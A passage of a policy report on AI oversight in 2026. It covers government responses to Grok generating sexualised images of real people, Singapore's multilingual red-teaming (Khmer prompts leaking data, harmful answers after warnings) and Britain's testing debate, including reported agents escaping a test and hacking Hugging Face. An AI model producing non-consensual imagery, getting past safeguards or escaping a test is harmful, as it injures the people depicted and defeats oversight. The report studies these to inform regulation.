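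The companies could have supplied better numbers. When Canada's privacy commissioner asked for a breakdown, X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count sexualised images on the standalone Grok service.

### What each side did, and when

India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice to remove obscene material and file a compliance report, according to Zeale's *Global backlash mounts over Musk’s Grok AI flooding X*. Other governments began by involving prosecutors, issuing a summons or imposing a block. Most of the dates for the companies' own steps come from what they told the Canadian commissioner.

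| Date | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | | Start investigating the images and removing some |
| 2–7 January 2026 | French ministers report X to prosecutors; India sends its notice; Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X | Continue removals |
| 8–9 January | Britain's prime minister raises a possible ban on X; Japan summons X's local subsidiary | Limit image-making through @Grok to paying users |
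| 10–12 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14–16 January | California and Canada's privacy commissioner open investigations; the Philippines blocks Grok | Bar all users from having @Grok put real people in revealing clothing |
| 21 January–1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia lift their blocks; the European Commission opens formal proceedings | Promise the Philippines to remove certain tools |
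| March | Ofcom finishes a planned two-month audit of X and Grok | Limit the standalone image tool to paying users |
| June | Canada's commissioner finds that both companies broke privacy law | Refuse to suspend the tool; promise outside audits |

### Whether blocking moved the company

X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, two days before Indonesia blocked Grok and four days before Ofcom opened its investigation. By then the companies had known about the problem for 11 days. They had also heard from governments with the power to take legal action. A referral to French prosecutors can lead to a criminal case, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The risk of prosecution or a fine could therefore explain the first restriction, but blocking could explain it only if X expected it.

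The first restriction was also weak. Futurism (2026) reported the next day that paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images. X may have introduced the restriction simply to sell subscriptions.

The restriction of 14 January fits the claim better. It followed two national blocks, the British investigation and a British announcement that creating such images would become a crime, and California's attorney general opened his investigation the same day. But X and xAI told Canada's commissioner that @Grok had already stopped answering prompts for sexualised images of identifiable people on 8 January, and that on 14 January they only extended this to the other versions of Grok. Futurism's account contradicts theirs. AI Forensics gives theirs some support, because it found that the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen to nearly 10 percent by 13 or 14 January, though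 part of the fall may reflect the loss of the free users.

Later events are better evidence that blocking works. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after xAI committed to removing specific tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X announced more safeguards. Japan instead gave X's subsidiary a written inquiry on 9 January, and a week later its minister said X had not replied. Japan's AI law has no penalty for ignoring such a request. However, X had announced its main restriction, which also applied in Japan, before the Philippines acted, so the Philippine block may have achieved little that was new.

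Several other pressures could explain the same dates:

- **App stores.** Campaigners delivered letters asking Apple and Google to remove the apps on 15 January, a day too late to explain the second restriction. Either company could have phoned X earlier.
- **Advertisers.** They may have complained privately, but X also had a commercial reason to do nothing. On 6 January its head of product reported the highest engagement in the company's history.
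- **Press coverage.** This was heavy throughout, so the timing can neither confirm nor exclude it.
- **Several states at once.** One block might have cost X little, whereas a run of them threatened to spread to larger markets.

A week after the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that it did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Ofcom had no power to investigate the making of illegal images there, because British law mainly covers what users share with one another. X therefore restricted Grok most where Ofcom had the most power, but the public could also see the images there, so either fear of the law or embarrassment could explain the pattern.

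Legal exposure probably prompted X to act, because X switched off part of the feature only in countries where such sexualised images were illegal. Bad publicity would have given it no reason to limit the change to those countries. Government blocks were one form of legal exposure, but nobody can measure their separate effect.

### Whether the restrictions worked

The ban on editing real people into revealing clothing applied to "all users, including paid subscribers", according to X's statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. Only the geoblock varied by country. Under X's rule, legislators could bring the geoblock to their country by outlawing the images. In Britain, creating or requesting such an image became a crime on 6 February.

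The January restrictions worked in part on X itself. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X told the Canadian commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner's office replied that it was unclear what total X had halved.

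The most careful outside measurement, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), covers 19 February to 27 March. It sampled two million public conversations with @Grok and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model screened these, and a person checked every case it flagged. In 3.05 percent of the conversations examined, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. Excluding users who said the picture was of themselves lowers the figure to 2.94 percent.

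The estimate is less certain than that narrow range suggests. Only one person did the final check, to spare others the material. In a trial on 200 conversations, three annotators sometimes disagreed about whether an image was intimate or showed a real person. The sample also excludes images that had disappeared and everything made in private. The 3 percent and Bouchaud's 53 percent can't be read as a before and after, because Bouchaud's figure is based on clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted requests that Grok had granted.

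Two of their findings suggest gaps in X's safeguards. Only 5 percent of the abusive conversations included a specific request to swap someone's clothes for swimwear, while 42 percent included a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body. The categories overlap, but the pattern would be consistent with a filter aimed mainly at requests for bikinis. Nine users accounted for a fifth of all the cases. X had told the Canadian commissioner that it suspended repeat offenders, so it was either slow to suspend them or failing to detect them.

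In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) also described explicit material still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in tests Grok had made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. It does not specify who ran the tests or when. On the four-step scale, the companies reached the "practice" step within weeks but have not reached the "verified result" step.

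### The companies' defence and the objection to blocking

X and xAI argued to the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They said that they had never intended Grok to make such images, that "adversarial users" had got past its safeguards with innocent-looking words, and that they were taking all reasonable steps. A maker of photo-editing software could argue much the same, and few people would hold it liable for every picture its customers altered.

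But Grok, unlike photo-editing software, edited the images on request and then published the results under the victims' own posts. The commissioner's office answered that the companies had built, hosted and profited from the tool. Many requests were also undisguised. Bouchaud found "remove" and "bikini" among the most common words in them. xAI's own privacy assessment had listed sexual exploitation as a possible misuse, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk.

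The free-speech objection is stronger against blocking than against the investigations. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship" after the prime minister raised a ban on X. He had an obvious interest, but the regulator, Ofcom, had similar doubts. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it can ask a court to order a block only in the most serious cases, and that it was unlikely to do so routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression. Blocking X would cut off millions of people who had never asked Grok for anything. It would also give ministers a tool they might later use against critics.

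How much lawful speech a block of Grok would restrict depends on when it happens. Fontana and colleagues confirmed abuse in fewer than one in a thousand of the public conversations they collected in February and March. In late December, by Bouchaud's figures, at least a quarter of the messages to @Grok asked for an image and about half of its images showed minimal attire, so perhaps one exchange in eight produced such a picture. The two studies measured different things, but the gap is wide enough to make a short block in early January far easier to defend than a long one in March. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, not X, and for about three weeks at most.

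Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, recommended that the companies suspend only Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, and Dufresne said "I can't force them to do it", according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*.

### The investigations in December 2026

Dufresne's findings of 11 June carry no penalty because Canadian privacy law gives him no power to issue orders or fines. He still regards the case as unresolved. The companies promised him quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards until they resolve the problem, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). If the audits include real test results, Canada could end up with the best evidence of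 any government, despite having the least power.

Ofcom has more power and has taken longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as open, with no provisional finding and another update due before the end of the year. The one quick result came when Ofcom found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X and raised this with the company, which changed its systems immediately. Ofcom then set aside the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content.

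The European Commission has been investigating since 26 January whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, and it had reached no decision by 3 December. X's own risk reports may be the best evidence against it. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules help much if regulators don't enforce existing ones, especially when the illegality is so clear.

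Enforcement also creates diplomatic problems. In September the US Justice Department asked to support X in its court challenge to an earlier EU fine of 120 million euros, as Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). That fine was mainly about X's blue checkmarks and was unrelated to Grok, but the Commission now knows that a penalty over Grok could also bring the US government into court.

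In France, investigators searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April. British and Irish data protection authorities have also opened cases. Jess Asato, a Labour MP whom Grok digitally undressed, has asked the High Court in London to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

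## India and Singapore: evidence about local languages and cultures

A chatbot's faults in Thai or Telugu are harder to notice than the faults in Grok's images, because only people who speak those languages can recognise them. Singapore has gathered evidence of such faults by organising tests with neighbouring countries, and has published the results. At the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, leading companies promised to do more testing in languages other than English. Neither government set a penalty for companies that didn't do what it asked.

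### Why a model can behave well in English and badly in Thai

A chatbot learns a language from written text, and far less text exists in Telugu than in English. As a result, it may misunderstand a question in Telugu or drift off topic. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which testers asked a model in Telugu about a man in Yokohama. The model produced a garbled biography of a film star, then switched to English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born.

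Developers teach a model what to refuse in a later stage of training. They rarely do this safety training outside English, and then only in a few widely used languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body. A model may therefore answer a request in Korean that it would refuse in English.

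Some harms are also invisible without local knowledge. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example from Thai. The idiom that translates literally as "old chicken, mother snakehead fish" often refers to someone whom long experience has made clever or skilled. A Thai tester gave a model a false and insulting definition of the phrase, as a description of a certain kind of older woman, and asked for a short explanation. The model agreed and added that such a woman is self-centred and won't take advice.

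The model's answer contained no slur, so a filter that looks for offensive words would probably pass it. An English speaker reading a translation would see a plausible note about a proverb. Only someone who knows the idiom can tell that the model has endorsed an invented insult. But the tester supplied the false meaning, and chatbots tend to agree with their users in any language. A tester could separate this tendency from weak Thai by telling the same model that the English phrase "old hand" means a stubborn old person. If the model corrected the English but accepted the Thai, its weak Thai would be the cause.

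Translating an English test into Thai would not have revealed this fault, because nobody writing a test in English would think of the idiom. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about health. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated Western test may omit questions that Indian users ask. Translation can also cause a good answer to be marked as bad. Canadian annotators working on Cantonese found that one test of copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

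### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore builds few of the AI models its people use. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained her interest in their safety by comparing AI to aviation. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), she pointed out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but it can't run an air hub without caring how safe the aircraft are.

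In November 2024 IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought 54 experts in language, culture and society to Singapore from nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. The experts red-teamed (deliberately looked for faults in) Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, a model from the national programme AI Singapore. Code names hid which model was which.

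IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users and not to attempt hacking. When participants thought an answer showed a harmful stereotype, they flagged it and gave a reason. A trained annotator decided whether to accept the flag. IMDA's associates judged the English answers, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language. Participants earned the most points for getting a biased answer with a single prompt, and 86 percent of the accepted cases took only one prompt.

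| Kind of bias | English: accepted of flagged | Regional languages: accepted of flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47%) | 245 of 352 (70%) |
| Geography and national identity | 88 of 180 (49%) | 214 of 330 (65%) |
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 115 of 207 (56%) | 190 of 298 (64%) |
| Social and economic status | 67 of 145 (46%) | 186 of 281 (66%) |
| Particular to one country | 35 of 79 (44%) | 92 of 119 (77%) |
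| Total | 408 of 829 (49%) | 927 of 1,380 (67%) |

The gap is widest for biases particular to one country, such as those about caste in India or age in Vietnam. This fits the idea that models do worst where local knowledge matters most, although the numbers in that row are small. IMDA groups the regional languages together in its totals, but it reported relatively high rates in Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It concluded that the models did significantly worse in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi than they did in English.

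These percentages are the share of participants' complaints that an annotator accepted. They are not the models' failure rates, because they leave out all the answers that nobody flagged. Different annotators reviewed the English and non-English complaints, so a stricter English panel could produce the same gap even if the models performed equally well across languages. IMDA acknowledged that acceptance varied a good deal between countries and that participants' fluency affected the results. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA suspected that a model might pick whichever came first. The exercise is good evidence that ordinary questions produce stereotypes in many Asian languages, but weaker evidence of how much worse the models do in those languages than in English.

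IMDA published the results in February 2025 to flag blind spots and urge developers to fix them, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. IMDA recommended that developers use more representative data, test in more languages and tell users which languages a model handles poorly. The published totals combine all four models, so no developer had to answer for its own score. This probably made it easier to get companies to take part but removed most of the pressure that publication could have put on them. IMDA did not report a fix by any of the four developers.

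In a second challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether simulated apps would leak protected data. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get an app to leak in English, but then got the same app to leak at once with a simple question in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. The difference is large, though it comes from one person testing one app. IMDA promised a full report later in 2026. Because the second challenge tested for data leaks instead of bias, it can't show whether developers had done anything about the stereotypes found in the first. IMDA thanked seven developers and technology companies for supporting the 2024 event, including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but only AI Singapore and Google in 2026. The new design may have needed fewer models.

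### The joint tests by national institutes

Singapore also led a more controlled comparison, a multilingual test that followed an earlier joint test. An international network of national AI safety institutes ran the earlier test in November 2024 as a "proof-of-concept", according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). In the multilingual test, institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain gave the same prompts to two models in up to ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the test, and people who knew each language checked the answers.

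Human annotators found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74 percent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, but all were within about 10 to 15 percent of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. Both models protected privacy less well in English than in some of the other languages. The Canadian team tested Cantonese on a smaller set of prompts and found unacceptable answers about as often in Cantonese as in English.

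For companies, the most important result is that AI graders can miss harmful answers. Testers often have another AI model grade answers because reading thousands of them is slow. Vij and colleagues found that such a model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the AI grader accepted it because of the warning. A company that relies on automatic grading in Japanese could therefore think its model is safer than it is.

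Vij and colleagues ran most of the tests only once and had few annotators per language, so differences of a few points mean little. The two models were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, both already old by 2026. Anyone can download them, so the institutes did not need the companies' permission. But the published scores are labelled "Model A" and "Model B", so readers can't tell which developer's model got which scores. IMDA's pooling had also protected developers from being singled out.

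### What companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" but read out four, the last three nearly the same. One of the two is to improve understanding of how people use AI, through "anonymized and aggregated insights" that help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The other is "strengthening multilingual and contextual evaluations", especially in the Global South.

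Companies are to publish their findings on usage by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027, and to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). They keep "flexibility in choice of tools and evaluation methodologies", according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The minister's announcement set no minimum score and named no one to check the results. A company could therefore test its model in Telugu, find that it did badly, and release it anyway without breaking its commitment.

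The lists of signatories differ slightly. The Asia Group names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage by first name, but the longer list has only 11 companies, so there may be another signatory. xAI is on neither list.

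Reactions were mixed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell considered it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that delegates had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of these topics made it into the official outcome. Bhatia and colleagues welcomed the pledge on languages as a "massive step forward" but worried that it would become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly, and they want the testing done by people the companies have not chosen.

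### Whether any company changed what it does

No company appears to have publicly credited the Singapore tests, the joint tests or the New Delhi pledge with a change to a model or a decision to delay a release. At the time of the summit, though, Anthropic announced evaluations suited to India with three local organisations, Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. On the four-step scale this is a pledge, or practice if the work has started. But Anthropic made the announcement as it opened an office in Bengaluru, so it had probably planned this before Vaishnaw spoke.

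The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited Singapore's challenge, the joint test and the New Delhi commitments in its July brief. It advised developers to check AI graders separately in each language before relying on them, much as Vij and colleagues had recommended. It also mentioned that MLCommons, which produces a widely used safety test in English, French and Chinese, plans versions in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The Forum's advice counts only as a statement, but it is specific enough that outsiders could later ask each member whether it had followed the advice.

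### Whether India gets attention because of its size

The companies may have come to New Delhi for customers. India had become Anthropic's second-largest market, OpenAI had agreed to be the first customer of a new Indian data-centre business, and the government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, as Nolan reported. The companies also had little reason to fear Indian regulation. At the summit, India and the United States pledged to favour growth over restriction in their rules for AI.

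The comparison with Singapore supports the sceptic. Singapore had spent more than a year producing test results, and India had mainly supplied testers for that work through the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Yet India got the heads of the leading companies to make a promise on stage. Companies had also favoured Hindi, India's largest language, before any of this. When IMDA surveyed language support for its 2024 challenge, it listed the Meta, Cohere and Anthropic models as supporting Hindi but not Malay. Hindi was also one of the two languages in which IMDA saw no significant decline from English, so on the evidence alone companies had more reason to attend to Thai or Malay.

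Market size explains the content of the pledge less well. The signatories promised to test under-represented languages across the Global South, although a company that wanted only Indian customers could have promised better Hindi. Bhatia and colleagues credit the broader promise to years of work by language researchers and campaigners. Better testing in Khmer or Kiswahili would suggest that the evidence had mattered, because both languages offer far smaller markets than India's.

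Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to make a chatbot fluent in a local language than to make it safe in it. If a chatbot writes clumsy Telugu, millions of customers will notice, and some will switch to a rival. Very few will learn that it answers a dangerous request in Telugu that it would have refused in English, so the company has less reason to look for that fault unless outsiders test for it.

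## Britain's AI Security Institute and the case for mandatory testing

Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, mainly does outside testing of AI models, including some of the most capable ones before their public release. British ministers can therefore meet a company with their own test results, whereas Canada's ministers had little more than what OpenAI chose to disclose. But the institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in 2026 MPs pressed the government to make such tests compulsory.

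### How a test works

No statute governs the institute's pre-deployment testing, in which people from outside a company examine its model before public release. The institute and the company arrange the testing between themselves, and the company chooses which model to share, how early to share it, and how much supporting information to provide.

The institute concentrates on severe risks. Its staff test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might act outside its users' control. They also try to get past the safeguards that should stop the model from giving dangerous help. To measure what a model can do, they need a version with those safeguards switched off. When the public version refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer.

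The institute reports its findings privately to the developer, whose staff decide what to do. Suppose the testers have a model for two weeks and find on the tenth day that a safeguard against helping with biological weapons fails. The developer can postpone the release, repair the safeguard and ask the institute to test it again. It can also decide that the finding isn't serious, or release the model on schedule and repair the safeguard later, and the institute has no power to stop it.

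Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended this arrangement to the MPs and peers of the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He described a combination of the institute's work before release and "robust regulatory enforcement" afterwards, under existing laws on matters such as privacy and equality. Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system in advance. The example that came to Narayan's mind was a set of conditions on automated decision-making in a 2025 data law. When she pointed out that medicines need approval before they can be sold, he said he thought AI was much more like the internet.

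### What the findings have changed

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the science department's annual report in crediting the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. The count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published more detailed accounts of the institute's work in September 2025. OpenAI described its work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse. In response, the company fixed its products, enforced its policies more strictly and further trained the systems that detect misuse. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*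 that one of the institute's findings led it to restructure its safeguards.

Repairs like these count as practice on the four-step scale. They become a verified result if the institute repeats its attack on the repaired model and the attack fails. No promise in OpenAI's letter to Canada has reached that step. The developers also test their own models and might have found some of the same flaws, but when a company receives a detailed report of a weakness and then changes the component that failed, the report probably caused the change. A more serious doubt is that both accounts come from companies describing work that went well. Findings that a developer rejected would be more revealing, but neither the developers nor the institute has much reason to publish them.

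The government usually does not disclose even the names of the models it tests. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written question from January about Gemini 3, which Google DeepMind had let the institute test before release. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same access to their latest models. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. Confidentiality presumably makes developers more willing to share their models. But it also means that MPs can't tell which developers cooperate, so a company that withholds a model from testing seldom faces public consequences.

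### When companies keep a model back

Doubts about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. Developers agreed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 to submit new models for testing, and companies made further safety pledges in Seoul the next year. Computer Weekly reported that by the spring of 2024, MPs on the science committee were worried by Politico reports that the institute had been unable to get some models before release. Their chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name any developers that did not submit their models, according to Wired-Gov. Narayan's answer in January 2026 shows that ministers had chosen not to name them.

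For a time they could point to good results. Narayan told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute had worked with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

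By September, the institute's access looked much less secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November that the institute's way of working was under threat because it depends on the goodwill of the leading developers.

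The American government can also block Britain's access to American models. In July the Commons science committee cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, and later limits on OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Even if a British law required companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, it could not make the US government allow their export.

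### The AI bill that has not come

Labour won the 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its programme, the new government said more cautiously that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. No bill followed. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the plans by at least a year because they wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright.

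MPs were still asking the government about AI legislation on 20 May 2026, in a Commons exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces. One MP challenged the government's reliance on voluntary commitments when leading scientists were comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear weapons. Narayan replied that regulation already applies wherever people use AI, and that the voluntary arrangements are additional. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan said the government had delivered 75 percent of its plan for AI and growth, but did not mention a bill.

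The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. She argued that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and that even Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, now wanted compulsory vetting before release. The Grok example is weaker than it sounds, because a law on testing new models might well have missed xAI's editing button, which was a change to a product rather than a new model. The institute also looks mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks. Outsiders could not tell whether it had tested Grok, because Narayan had declined to say in January.

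Narayan's main legal answer was the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another, so a chatbot that is none of these can fall outside it. The 2026 act allows ministers to bring such chatbots under the rules on illegal content. Ofcom might then be able to investigate images that people make privately in Grok's separate app, which it could not do in January. But these rules concern what a chatbot gives its users. They give nobody the right to examine a model before release, and they would not obviously cover a model whose main danger is its skill at finding flaws in software.

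Pressure grew over the summer. On 4 June, a peer who wanted to turn the government's AI principles into law quoted the view of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the law as "patchy and confused". The committee objected that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that powerful developers can pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems. It was as concerned about discrimination and surveillance as about catastrophes, and tests by the AI Security Institute would do little to prevent discrimination or surveillance.

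Narayan had by then gained a seat at cabinet meetings. On 4 September, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient now that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to him about regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That wording allows for compulsory testing but does not commit the government to it.

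At the Labour conference a few days later he went a little further and called testing "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026). But he was arguing mainly for stronger defences against attacks and for international principles. On 1 October he placed himself between "boomerism" and "doomerism" (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

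### The companies before the Business Committee

Byrne's committee had found even the institute hard to reach. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. On 22 September it published letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions it might put to them:

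- Should companies decide for themselves whether a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or should the law require tests before release?
- Would they accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deception by a model, failed safeguards and signs that people are losing control of it?
- What stops competition between companies or countries from lowering safety standards, and which international requirements should be compulsory?

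All four companies gave evidence on 13 October, but none sent its chief executive. According to the witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith and OpenAI sent Tom Duff Gordon, who each lead their company's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google DeepMind sent Owen Larter, a senior director, and Meta sent Rob Sherman, its vice president for global policy. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the committee that they left over safety concerns, and the MPs questioned the companies about that evidence.

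OpenAI and Anthropic urged the MPs to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that credits Wired. It does not specify whether either company accepted compulsory testing or incident reporting, and it gives no position for Google DeepMind or Meta. The four companies evidently did not agree. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne complained of "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules. He also said that senior officials, who gave evidence last, had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when to act.

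A company's general request for regulation counts only as a statement on the four-step scale, and it is easy to make. A company can sincerely want a law that binds its rivals and still oppose a test that might delay its own next release. Byrne's committee could find out where each company stands by asking for written answers to the committee's first two questions, which are specific enough to answer yes or no.

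Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). In it, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs praised the institute's work and staff but stressed that it is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that the institute sees a new model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

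The lack of a legal power to get access to models is one of ten gaps that the committee identified in Britain's framework. The committee also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory incident reporting and a power to restrict or halt a model. Other gaps concern liability, whistleblowers and models that anyone can download, which a company can't recall. The committee also found weak controls on training and on how companies use a model internally before release. Testing a model shortly before launch is too late to prevent accidents in the laboratory, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test.

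### Burnham's guardrails and Reynolds's refusal

Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up much of this on 30 November. The day before, he had received *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* from the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They stressed how uncertain they were but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that these methods will work on more powerful systems.

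The letter is only a forecast, but the companies were unlikely to dismiss it. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he told MPs that some people in the labs thought intervention was needed. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript of the exchange.

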